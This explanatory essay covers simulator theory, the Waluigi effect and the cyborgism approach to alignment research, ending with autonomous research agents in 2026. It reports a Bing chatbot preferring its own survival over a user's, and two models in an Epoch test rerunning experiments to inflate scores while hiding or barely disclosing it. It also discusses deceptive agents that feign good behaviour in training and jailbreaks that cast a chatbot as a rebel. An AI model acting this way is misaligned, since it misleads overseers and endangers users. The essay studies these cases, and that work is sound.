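Another difficulty arises after training, when people act on the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine investors who ask a model for next year's share price. They sell if it predicts a fall and buy if it predicts a rise, which moves the price in the predicted direction. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should make.

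Pre-training also leaves open whether a model takes into account how its predictions affect the world. Its predictions never influenced its training text, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for doing this. A model that did might select predictions that make the world easier to predict. This is worrying because, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

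To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict a world where nobody reads its output. For example, people could commit to ignoring the prediction whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the model what happens in that case. This would fail if other AIs were predicting the model's output and people acted on their predictions, so Hubinger and colleagues prefer prompts describing a world without any powerful AI. janus had listed self-fulfilling predictions as an open question. It remains open because it depends on how models generalise, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of log-loss.

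### Models that learn another aim

The most serious possibility is that the network is a deceptive agent rather than a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that has a goal other than prediction, understands that it is in training, and predicts well so that training won't change it. Its loss could be as low as an honest predictor's.

They consider this less likely with pre-training than with most other kinds of training. To satisfy human preferences, a network needs a detailed specification of what people want, and a simple long-term goal combined with deception might be easier to learn. Prediction is a simpler goal. Any capable model already needs extensive knowledge of the world, and "predict the next token" adds very little to it, so a deceptive agent loses most of its advantage in simplicity.

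The authors find a weakness in their argument that a predictor is simpler than a deceptive agent. A predictor must also represent how its data was collected, including what would count as data in unfamiliar circumstances. A deceptive agent needs no fixed rule for this, because it can choose whatever interpretation gives it the most power, and that might make it the simpler of the two. The authors also expect that a model will eventually learn what it is, since this helps a little in predicting text about AI. Their comparison of simplicity is theoretical, and they look to tools that inspect a network's internals to determine which kind of model training has produced.

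### A harmless simulator with a harmful character

Even a pure predictor can generate a character who seeks power, because many people and fictional villains do. In *Simulators*, janus says that training gives the model no incentive to control its prompt, but adds in a footnote that a simulated character might try to if it knew what was happening. Scott Alexander's post about the essay, *Janus Simulators*, similarly suggests that a pure simulator may be nothing to worry about, but that one successfully simulating an agent with bad goals could be dangerous.

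Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, but they warn readers not to take much comfort from this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, told a user in February 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. They say it was playing a human character with an instinct for survival, because most of the speakers who call themselves "I" in the training text are human. A chatbot that can send email or use a bank account could still swindle someone out of real money while only playing a role.

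The distinction still helps diagnose why a chatbot gives false information. Shanahan and colleagues separate three cases and propose tests for telling them apart. If the chatbot is making things up, regenerating the reply should produce many different answers. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it should repeat the same mistake. If it is playing a deceiver, its lies should change with what the listener knows. For example, a tester playing two different buyers could catch a chatbot posing as a dishonest car dealer, because it would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

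### Prompts that lead to a malign AI

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to get alignment research from a model by having it predict what human researchers would write. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The second prompt made an ambitious document more plausible, but the output gave no evidence that the model could supply the solution.

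More capable models would create a new problem, because a prompt that describes research beyond human ability is evidence that an AI wrote it, and that AI might be malign. Chess has gone through a similar change. An exceptionally strong game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022.

The danger follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a malign superintelligence exists and would publish a fake solution to the alignment problem, and 1 in 100,000 that people find a real one this year. A prompt then presents a solution as already published. If these are the only two explanations, the malign AI is ten times as likely to be the author, with a probability of about 91%. An accurate predictor would usually continue the text as that AI would.

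A language model could predict what a malign superintelligence would write even if the model isn't one itself and its training text contains nothing by one. It only has to be able to represent the possibility that one exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we also shouldn't trust a human researcher who was trying to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do.

They consider several remedies, each with a drawback:

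- The prompt could describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a prompt only supplies observations, which a superintelligence could fake. The risk can't fall below the probability the model gives to such an AI already existing.
- Developers could train only on older text, from a time when that probability was lower. This would mean giving up a lot of useful data.
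- They could remove all AI-written text from the training data. A malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
- Users could split the research into many short, separate tasks. If each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, they should expect to meet one in about a hundred runs.
- Users could ask for less, and stay within what a group of very capable people might achieve in, say, five years. Beyond that level the approach no longer works.

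Despite these problems, the authors called careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Their argument about malign AI requires a predictor that weighs remote possibilities well, which GPT-3.5 did not do reliably. As the authors acknowledge, the model might also infer a more innocent explanation for a surprising prompt, such as a world in which alignment research is further ahead. They do offer one suggestive example, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and credited it to "an AI writer" at the end. But that model had been through post-training, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

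### The Waluigi effect

In the malign-AI case, the user asks for too much. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, argued that asking for good behaviour can also backfire, because training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite from it. The effect is named after Waluigi, the mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

In Nardo's example prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and Bob eagerly agrees. Bob may be sincere, or he may secretly love croissants and live under a tyranny that controls what people eat for breakfast. The model has to allow for both possibilities. Nardo gives three reasons to expect the secret croissant lover. First, rules often appear near examples of people breaking them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Second, describing a character takes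 a lot of information, but once that is done, specifying its opposite takes very little more. Third, stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an opposite, as *101 Dalmatians* follows its kind dog lovers with Cruella de Vil.

Nardo then conjectured that chatbots tend to get stuck in the bad character. A rude character may be polite for a while, so no amount of politeness rules it out, but one insult rules out a character who is always polite. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which the Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again.

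A commenter found a mistake in this argument. Suppose a good character always writes A, a bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both characters are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds that the character is good. After ten As, the probability that it is good is 99.9%. The chance of ever seeing a B, calculated from the start, never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

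Another commenter replied that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is ten letters, the probability of the bad character never drops below 1 in 1,025. A B will therefore appear eventually, and if the bad character writes only B from then on, the model will keep simulating that character.

A longer memory makes this problem much rarer. Suppose the bad character is more patient and reveals itself only 1% of the time. Once a memory of 100 letters is full of As, the expected wait for the first B is about 370 letters. With a memory of 1,000 letters, it is over two million. Nardo accepted that memory limits favour the bad character but conceded that the change isn't inevitable, because the model might also get stuck in something harmless, such as repeating one word forever.

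Nardo's further claim, that RLHF probably makes catastrophe more likely, has much weaker support. Nardo argued that a deceptive character would behave well in training and so survive. A commenter answered that training strengthens only the characters that appear in it, and that one piece of Nardo's evidence came from models without RLHF. Nardo also cited experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Shanahan and colleagues summarise these more cautiously, saying that some RLHF made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

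*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* suggests another limit. Training for a desirable trait shouldn't make its opposite any easier to find if the trait is simple and both are already common in the training text. The Waluigi effect fits many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. Nardo wrote one that treated the chatbot as a secret rebel. But these jailbreaks show only that the chatbot can play a rebel, not that training for good behaviour made the rebel easier to bring out. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task leads to broad bad behaviour, is a separate effect with much better experimental evidence.

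### Conclusions that went too far

Habryka saw readers draw three conclusions from simulator theory. One of them, that language models could never exceed human skill, has clearly turned out to be false, since models have now surpassed people on some tasks. A model can combine knowledge from millions of writers, so its skill isn't limited to that of the best single writer.

Another conclusion was that base models can't be aware of their own situation. Habryka thought models trained with RLHF clearly have some of this awareness, but found it hard to tell whether base models do. The claim that base models can't have it is wrong, because knowing how it was made can help a model predict text about AI.

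The third was that developers can safely make models as large as they like. No single experiment could refute this, but a model that simulates more accurately also simulates dangerous characters more accurately, and the risk of it predicting a malign AI's output grows with its ability. nostalgebraist, who admired janus's essay, expected that future GPTs could be dangerous simply because they would imitate humans very well and know far more than any one person.

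One admirer of the essay concluded that safety measures from Bostrom's tradition don't apply to language models. janus, however, had written that much earlier alignment research is relevant to GPT but needs adapting, because it assumes that the trained system and the agent are the same thing. Davis, who defended the essay against Habryka, thought that AI might still kill everyone, though perhaps not for the reasons people had in mind in 2014.

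## How cyborgism divides the work between person and model

In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus compare plans to automate alignment research to the first cars, which were horse-drawn carriages with an engine in place of the horse. The planners divided a human researcher's job into tasks and asked which ones a machine could take over. A base model is poorly suited to such a job, so the planners then had to fix the model. Dupuis and janus proposed leaving the model as it was and having a person do the things it does badly, an approach that Connor Leahy of Conjecture named "cyborgism".

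### The four gaps

Dupuis and janus listed four weaknesses of the base models they had in 2023. They argued that each one is also useful to someone who isn't looking for an employee:

- Goal-directedness: an agent returns to its goal after a disturbance, but a base model goes wherever the text leads, and a small change of wording can send it somewhere else. This also means that it will follow any line of thought the person wants to try.
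- Long-term coherence: a base model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and its own mistakes become evidence that more mistakes should follow. But a person who has been stuck for a month can't forget that month, whereas the model starts afresh with every new prompt.
- Grounding: all the model's information about the present situation has to be in the prompt, including today's date. For the same reason, it will reason from a false or impossible premise without resisting, and in the voice of almost any character.
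- Robustness: the quality of the output varies a great deal. That is bad for a product that millions of people rely on, but good for someone who reads many outputs and keeps only the best.

A numerical example illustrates the last point. Suppose a chat model's continuations score 6 on average for usefulness, with a standard deviation of 1, while a base model's score 4 with a standard deviation of 3. Someone who reads only one continuation will do better on average with the chat model. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.4 for the chat model and 8.3 for the base model. The base model's best continuation scores higher on average with four or more samples from each model. This advantage disappears if the reader can't tell which continuation is best.

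The division of work also depends on the kind of writing. *the compleat cybornaut*, a practical guide that came out of the 2023 AI Safety Camp, distinguishes "variance-friendly" from "variance-hostile" work. A short story may still be good if it drifts in an unexpected direction, but a single false claim makes a scientific paper worse, and the model is then likely to continue it as a bad paper. The guide classes technical alignment research as "probably" variance-hostile, which is awkward for a method meant to speed up that research. It describes the looser parts of the work, such as looking for a research method or surveying the literature, as more promising.

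In a cyborg, the person has a goal, remembers the thread, knows which claims are about the real world and discards failed drafts. The model contributes very broad knowledge and fast drafts, and it doesn't get bored. It can also resume from any saved text, which no human colleague can do. Dupuis and janus compare an agent's preferences to a conductor, influencing its thinking at critical points so that many small steps add up to a larger result. In a cyborg, they write, "the human is the only one steering", so only the person's preferences have this role.

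As *the compleat cybornaut* points out, someone who knows little about a subject will struggle both to write a prompt that leads to good answers and to notice when an answer is invented.

### Why they wanted the gaps left open

Dupuis and janus thought of the four weaknesses as the missing pieces of a dangerous agent, whereas most developers would treat them as faults to fix. A system that pursues a goal for weeks, keeps track of its plan, knows its circumstances and rarely fails is close to what researchers in Bostrom's tradition worried about. Adding any of these abilities to a model so that it can do alignment research also makes it easier to build such a system for other purposes.

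The second argument for cyborgism was about timing. Delegating research to a model gains little while the model lacks abilities that a researcher needs. Once someone closes those gaps, delegation would gain a lot, but the same techniques would probably be enough to build an agent that could take control from people. The period in which automated researchers are both very useful and fairly safe might therefore be short. Cyborgism was meant to get value from models before that period began.

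Proponents of cyborgism argue that making an oracle or a genie instead of an agent doesn't avoid the problem. A good oracle has to try to answer correctly, stay focused while breaking a hard question into parts, and know current facts. A genie needs nearly all the skills of an agent. Research on either would therefore fill the same gaps in a model's abilities as research on agents.

The argument about what the repairs lead to is plausible, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers would delay the repairs much by abstaining. OpenAI and its competitors had commercial reasons to make models reliable and persistent regardless of what a few alignment researchers did. Dupuis and janus expected powerful agents to arrive by default unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted alignment researchers to avoid speeding up that arrival and to get as much useful thinking as possible out of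 non-agents in the meantime.

### From AI Dungeon to Loom

The working method predates the cyborgism proposal. When janus played AI Dungeon in 2020, GPT-3's first continuation was usually far worse than what it would produce after a few more tries. Each retry took about 15 seconds, and the game could not keep two good continuations of the same passage. janus saved the alternatives in linked documents, which soon became too many to manage, and then copied them into a drawing program as a branching tree.

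Next, janus built a web page that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The only change was that janus could now choose from more options, but the stories improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced the game's owners had secretly installed a better model.

In one story, a character interrupted a fight to explain that a "Loom of Time" wove reality out of possible futures. janus branched the story, had another character ask about the device, and in a later branch found an operating manual for it, which described the kind of interface janus had been wanting. janus thought the story had come to be about branching text because someone preoccupied with the subject had made so many of the selections. But janus had planned only on a revelation that broadly resembled the problem, not on a manual. After getting direct access to GPT-3,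 janus built the interface and called it Loom.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) presented an early version of the idea in *Multiversal views on language models*. They described language models as "multiverse generators" and built and tested a GPT-3 writing interface based on that description. They were interested in fiction and the imagination, and the argument that this way of working is safer than delegation came two years later.

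### A session in Loom

Loom stores text as a tree. Each node holds a passage, and the nodes below it hold different continuations of that passage. When the user asks for more text, the program sends the model only the text on the path from the top of the tree to the current node.

Suppose a researcher wants new ideas for catching an AI that behaves well only when people are watching. The developer socketteer, in *loom*, the program's public code page, lists a keyboard command for each of the operations in this session:

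1. Write a premise. A bare question might lead to a list of further questions, so the researcher writes the opening of a document in which good ideas would be likely to appear. It might be the minutes of a meeting in 2031 at which three engineers explain how they caught a deceptive model.
2. Generate several continuations, say eight. Perhaps three of them repeat the premise, two wander off into office politics, and two offer ideas the researcher already knows. In the eighth, an engineer mentions that the model made fewer spelling mistakes during tests.
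3. Pick the eighth. The others stay in the tree.
4. Edit it. The researcher deletes a dull last sentence and types "What we had missed was" in its place. Loom can save the edited passage next to the original instead of overwriting it.
5. Branch again from the new ending. The next eight continuations all take the spelling mistakes as given, and they differ over what the engineers had missed.
6. Go back. Five passages later the minutes have turned into a courtroom drama. The researcher returns to the last good passage, which a bookmark makes easy to find, and generates new continuations there.

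The researcher still has to decide outside Loom whether spelling mistakes would reveal anything about a real model. GPT-3 has no information about a meeting in 2031, and the premise can lead it to make things up.

janus calls this procedure "manual iterative rejection sampling". The number of continuations per step depends on how soon a good enough one appears. By janus's account it averages under 5 but can rise above 100, depending on the situation, and the next branching point is usually no more than a paragraph away. janus writes little by hand, often half a sentence or a single word, partly because the text may be in a style that janus finds hard to imitate.

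The largest tree janus had made by 2023 came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages, or 3% of the text. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words. For most of those 300 pages, the beginning of the story was therefore no longer in the model's input, and janus had to remember the story as a whole. Loom helps a little by letting the user attach a hidden note to a node, and the model receives the note along with the visible text.

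*the compleat cybornaut* recommends generating 5 to 10 continuations near the top of the tree, where variety is most useful, and fewer than 3 further down. It also gives advice on temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Values from 0.5 to just above 1 worked best with base models, while values above 1.5 mostly produced gibberish. A user stuck in a boring passage can temporarily raise the temperature or generate more continuations.

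### How much selection can steer

The surprising part of janus's account is the claim to "surprisingly precise control" with almost no typing. We can work out an upper limit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies at most three bits, because three such questions are enough to single out one of eight things:

log₂ 8 = 3

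A person who chooses among eight continuations forty times supplies at most 120 bits of information without typing a word, enough to pick out one path from 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The figure is lower if the choices are predictable. For example, someone who takes the first continuation 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other seven, supplies only about 0.75 bits per choice rather than 3.

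Doubling the number of continuations adds only one bit to a choice, which is why janus chooses so often. Choosing from 100 continuations supplies 6.6 bits, little more than twice the 3 bits from choosing among eight, but takes more than twelve times the reading. A user can supply 120 bits by choosing from eight continuations forty times, which means reading 320 short passages. To supply 120 bits in a single choice, the user would have to read about 10³⁶ complete texts. Frequent choices cost more money, however, because each request sends the whole preceding text to the model again.

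Three bits is also more than a choice from eight usually changes the writing. Suppose the user always picks the best continuation by some standard. That doesn't guarantee one from the model's best eighth, because about a third of the time none of the eight samples is that good. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a standard formula for how far picking the best of n shifts a model's output from its usual distribution:

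log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms and n = 8, this gives 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Over forty choices, the shift is about 70 bits rather than 120.

By choosing among continuations, a user can still get text that the model would almost never produce on its own. If a story takes a certain turn once in 1,000 continuations, the user needs about 1,000 samples on average to see it. But if the story can get there through three smaller turns, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one is in the text, a user who keeps each turn as it appears needs only about 30 samples on average. *the compleat cybornaut* calls pruning "implicit conditioning" because the model conditions each new passage on the ones the user has kept.

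Typing supplies information much faster than choosing among the model's continuations. If the model gave a word a probability of 1 in 1,000, typing it supplies about 10 bits, more than choosing one of eight options three times. A few words at the right place can therefore save a lot of reading, which fits janus's habit of adding fragments. But clumsy words are evidence too, so the model may continue in the same style.

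If each of the forty passages is 100 tokens long and each token resolves three bits of uncertainty, random sampling supplies about 12,000 bits, a hundred times as many as the 120 bits from the user's choices. The person can decide what a text is about and where it goes, but most of the details come from the model's probabilities and chance. janus noticed this in practice and wrote that a writer could control any feature of a story, but only a limited number at once.

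This also limits the sense in which only the human steers. If a preference in the model affects all eight continuations in the same way, it remains whichever one the human picks. One commenter who was enthusiastic about the cyborgism post still called the steering claim false if "stated unconditionally". The claim holds if the model's probabilities reflect no aims of its own. According to simulator theory, this is true of base models, but Loom doesn't test it.

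### What the selector looks for

janus published a long example of the method in *language ex machina*, an essay about language and computation. The model was code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 base model, and the prompt was little more than the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code". janus chose among continuations in Loom and made occasional small edits. In the discussion that followed, janus said that the content was "very much due to me", although janus had written almost none of the words. janus also credited the text with at least one new idea, an analogy between sampling from GPT and quantum measurement.

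Some readers told janus that the essay was among the most profound things they had ever read. Another called it "fog" and objected to its dead links and an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman. janus had warned in a note that not everything in the essay was true and that most of the links didn't work. janus's choices made the essay more interesting to janus but no more accurate, because janus was selecting for interesting ideas, not accuracy.

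Selected text is also poor evidence of what a model normally writes. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* quotes part of another Loom story, in which Harry Potter's teacher describes magical books full of branching worlds and seems close to working out that a language model is writing the scene. Alexander explained this apparent self-awareness as a "rigged demo", because janus had used Loom for a long time and picked a favourite, and Alexander had then quoted the best parts.

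Some evidence on selection comes from researchers with no connection to janus. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), 129 crowd workers wrote short texts with GPT-3, using interfaces that offered one suggestion or three. Some versions also let them type instructions to the model. When they had both three suggestions and the instruction box, they preferred choosing a suggestion to writing an instruction, which took effort. This supports janus's view that choosing is a natural way to control a model. But the study covered only short texts and at most three suggestions, and it measured what people preferred to do rather than whether they thought better.

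### The neocortex prosthesis

Dupuis and janus also sketched a longer-term plan, which they warned was "extremely speculative". It starts from the idea that much of the human brain is a predictive model that learns from experience, somewhat like GPT. They called the comparison with GPT their most tenuous claim and acknowledged that they had no background in neuroscience. People already use this inner model when they imagine what a friend would say, or picture a plan going wrong to find out why it might.

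The plan is to use GPT in the same way, until it works like an extra part of the brain, a "neocortex prosthesis". Better tools would come first, then models trained on one person's notes and choices. Later, people might share their personal models, or prompt them with brain recordings and eye movements as well as text. None of these later steps existed when the post was written. The personal models would also create a danger, as the post notes, because a record of how a person steers a model is useful data for anyone who wants to automate the steering.

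### Later tools

Most of Loom's successors keep its loop and make it more convenient. Conjecture had its own version, Bonsai. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* puts the tree in a note-taking program, where one keystroke generates several continuations at the cursor. *textile*, which looks like a hand-held game console, generates three branches from a new passage and works with both open models and chat models such as Claude.

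*the compleat cybornaut* proposes a larger change, using a base model to generate many directions and then a chat model to develop the most promising ones. The chat model reasons better and makes fewer things up. The proposal is tentative because the team had combined a base version of GPT-3 with a chat version of the much stronger GPT-4, and so couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the difference in training. This approach also weakens the original safety argument, since a model that Dupuis and janus suspected of having preferences now does part of the thinking.

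Pantheon, which members of the cyborgism project released in July 2024, reverses the usual roles. *Pantheon Interface* explains that the person writes and the AI does the prompting. The user types out a train of thought, one short thought at a time, as in a diary. AI characters called daemons read it and add questions or comments in the margin while the user keeps writing. The thoughts form a tree, as in Loom, so the user can go back and try another direction. Unlike in Loom, the branches contain the person's writing, and the daemons never read one another's comments.

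Pantheon's makers call Loom "LLM-centered" because its users adapt to the model and try not to disturb its natural behaviour. They call Pantheon "human-centered" because its model has to handle whatever the user writes. They first wrote prompts for base-model characters with interesting personalities, but the characters collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" when they were given a user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompts. Pantheon's daemons therefore run on a chat model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a base model only suggests what the user might write next.

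This also moves much of the selection from the person to the model. A default daemon lists many possible comments, narrows the list over several further prompts and shows the user only one, whereas Loom would show the user all the candidates. An early user who looked at the hidden steps thought many of the discarded questions were better than the ones the daemons had chosen. One of the makers had noticed the same thing. They had told the daemons to favour surprising comments, because otherwise the chat model kept giving the same stock responses, and this removed obvious but useful questions.

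## Objections to cyborgism and what came of it

Dupuis and janus listed several ways their plan could fail, including that it might make no real difference to alignment research and that it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Readers of *Cyborgism* developed these objections in the comments and added their own.

### The person as a bottleneck

Some readers applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when you speed up only part of it. One of them compared it to making a cake, where a hundred people can do the mixing very quickly but the baking takes as long as ever. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster, the speed of the whole job increases by a factor of:

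1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a model does half of a researcher's work instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher can work at most twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, the researcher would have to hand over at least 90% of the job to the model.

Cyborgism makes such a large share hard to reach, because the person reads and chooses at every step. If a researcher chooses among eight 75-word continuations forty times, they read 24,000 words to produce a text of 3,000. At 240 words a minute, the reading takes 100 minutes. If the researcher would have needed six hours to write that text unaided, drafting is now 3.6 times as fast. But if drafting normally takes ten hours of a 40-hour week, the week's work as a whole is only 1.22 times as fast. Even instant drafting would raise this only to 1.33. The commenter who brought up the law made a similar guess, and would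 have been "very surprised" if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%.

*the compleat cybornaut* concedes much of this. It warns of a high "alignment tax" (performance given up for safety), because a person working with a non-agentic model might be considerably less productive than an agent working alone.

One reply was that the same bottleneck would limit the damage from a cyborg that went wrong, since the person would keep it from improving itself at machine speed. Dupuis and janus answered that they had always mainly hoped people and models would do kinds of thinking that neither could do before, rather than speed up existing work. Amdahl's law doesn't rule this out, because it only compares times for the same job. But this hope had the least evidence of any part of the proposal.

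### Who is steering

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. If someone becomes a cyborg without understanding the process, they might end up in control, the machine might take over, or the result might be something in between. Only the first outcome seemed safe enough to Krueger.

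Another commenter thought a person and a machine working together might develop a goal that neither had at the start, and doubted that a failure would look like a struggle between them. The commenter still considered this problem easier in many ways than aligning an autonomous AI, because it would develop gradually and technology has always influenced how people think.

Dupuis and janus acknowledged that they had no formal account of agency. They wanted one so that the project wouldn't have to rely entirely on the good judgment of the people doing it.

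janus's testimony shows why a user's own impression can't settle the question. janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change during a session. That is a sensible way to explore ideas, but it means that the model's output influences what the person wants. Someone could feel in control throughout and still finish with aims that the text had suggested. One possible check would be to write down the aims beforehand and have somebody else judge whether the finished text served them.

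A model can also influence the result without having any goals. The post had said that alignment researchers needn't care about the embarrassing output that leads companies to post-train their models. A commenter objected that if a model's output presents it as fact that men are doctors and women are nurses, the model represents the world inaccurately, and a researcher should want that fixed.

### Help for capabilities research

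Dupuis and janus were most worried that tools for alignment researchers would work just as well for people trying to make AI more capable. They thought a tool for open-ended thinking might help alignment research more, because alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, whereas capabilities research depends on trial and error with quick feedback. But they didn't rely on this argument, because capabilities research had come so far by trial and error that it might also benefit a great deal from better thinking.

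Proponents of cyborgism considered avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work out of the box. These precautions would probably fail just when the tools became good enough for others to want them. The stricter options were to keep the work secret or shut the project down.

There was also a risk of building agents by accident, because making a tool more useful often means giving it some agency. In their example, engineers can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and the aim of the launcher, but at some point the only way to improve it further is to install a computer that steers it towards the target.

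By 2024, ordinary chat models seemed to be helping capabilities research more than alignment research. Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, compared using them for programming with using them for the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. If the code was bad at first, Demski could keep pointing out faults until it worked, but said of alignment work, "I just get garbage". This was puzzling because both jobs involve turning an informal description into a formal one. Demski suggested that the training data might contain too little alignment theory, or that the subject might be harder. The models also tended to agree with everything and repeat the user's points back.

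Demski said this was a general impression, not the result of systematic experiments. Language models help beginners more than experts, so the contrast may partly mean that Demski was a better alignment researcher than programmer. A commenter added that many people in AI safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where the models do help.

Demski shared cyborgism's dislike of autonomy and compared the chat models to a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report before hearing the whole request. But Demski wanted to train the models further. Engineers would work alongside safety researchers and build tools for correcting particular passages and previewing how each correction would change the model's later answers. The researchers would need their own approach to alignment, because otherwise their whole plan would be to use AI to speed up the use of AI.

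### Harm to the user

A commenter called Flipnash had used a similar branching method and warned others about it. After long sessions, Flipnash felt no barrier between the generated text and their own thoughts, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. A cruel remark from a character could then hurt. The model would also continue a despairing line of thought for as long as the user did, and lack of sleep made both effects worse.

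janus had experienced the same merging, and had designed interfaces to bring it about. janus replied that seeing many continuations at once gives some protection, because it shows how arbitrary each one is. A user also seems less likely to become attached to a constantly changing text than to a chatbot with a stable personality. janus nevertheless called the practice psychologically fraught and thought that only healthy and resilient people should take it up.

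Another worry was that people would use simulations to escape the real world. janus expected those who cared about alignment to stay focused on it, partly because the experience was disturbing as well as fun. All of this is based on the recollections of a few enthusiasts, so we can't tell from them how often immersion does harm. People who stopped because it hurt them are less likely to have joined the discussion.

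### What the method produced

The most detailed account of the method's usefulness is mixed. janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was still too weak and direct contributions to the field are difficult. janus had used it to explore new concepts, draft forum posts from outlines and generate imaginary comments on those drafts. It became a running joke that GPT-3 had already given janus a collaborator's idea days or months earlier. But GPT-3 wasn't good enough to help much with technical work such as formalising an idea, and janus had only used it intensively for about six months.

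janus claimed much larger indirect gains. These included the ideas in *Simulators*, although GPT-3 did little of the writing. In 2020 janus also wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Most researchers recognised its value only two years later. janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 had noticed it early too. That suggests that the benefit came from spending many hours with the model, which is a good argument for studying base models closely but a weaker one for using them as part of one's own thinking.

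In 2023, Dupuis led a cyborgism team of eleven participants at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out research projects. Dupuis fell ill at the start, but the team still worked on six main projects, according to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. One group built a tool called Scaffold. Kanad Chakrabarti led an experiment in writing with heavy use of GPT, which produced *the compleat cybornaut* and a philosophical piece, *The Philosophical Cyborg*. Another group practised steering code-davinci-002 in Loom and entered a post on collective identity in an alignment contest.

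Much of this output was tools, training and writing about cyborgism itself. The contest entry came closer to the agenda's goal of using base models to make progress on alignment. Participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, also worked on cyborgism that year, and Pantheon followed in 2024.

The tools may have put some people off. One reader who tried Loom after the post appeared found it fun but sometimes frustrating, and learned that the public version was old and hard to use and that newer versions were private. Three years later, LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* was still a stub, listing Demski's essay and Pantheon alongside loosely related posts, including one about whole-brain emulation.

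### Research by autonomous agents

Delegating research to autonomous agents, the approach that cyborgism opposed, has gone much further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of delegated research tasks that the company's agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

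Delegation avoids much of the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 46 hours per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. But running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, and someone still has to check it and handle failed tasks.

The agents are also much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2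 Astra. Suggesting new ideas was supposed to be the base model's great strength in a cyborg, and agents have begun to do it too.

An outside assessment suggests that AI assistance is speeding up AI development. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

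Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for the slower training and excluded improvements that came from rerunning experiments. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

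Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 disclosed the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't disclose them at all. Newer models that probably had the human method in their training data still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. The test covered a single invention, but it gives a concrete example of why Dupuis and janus distrusted delegation.

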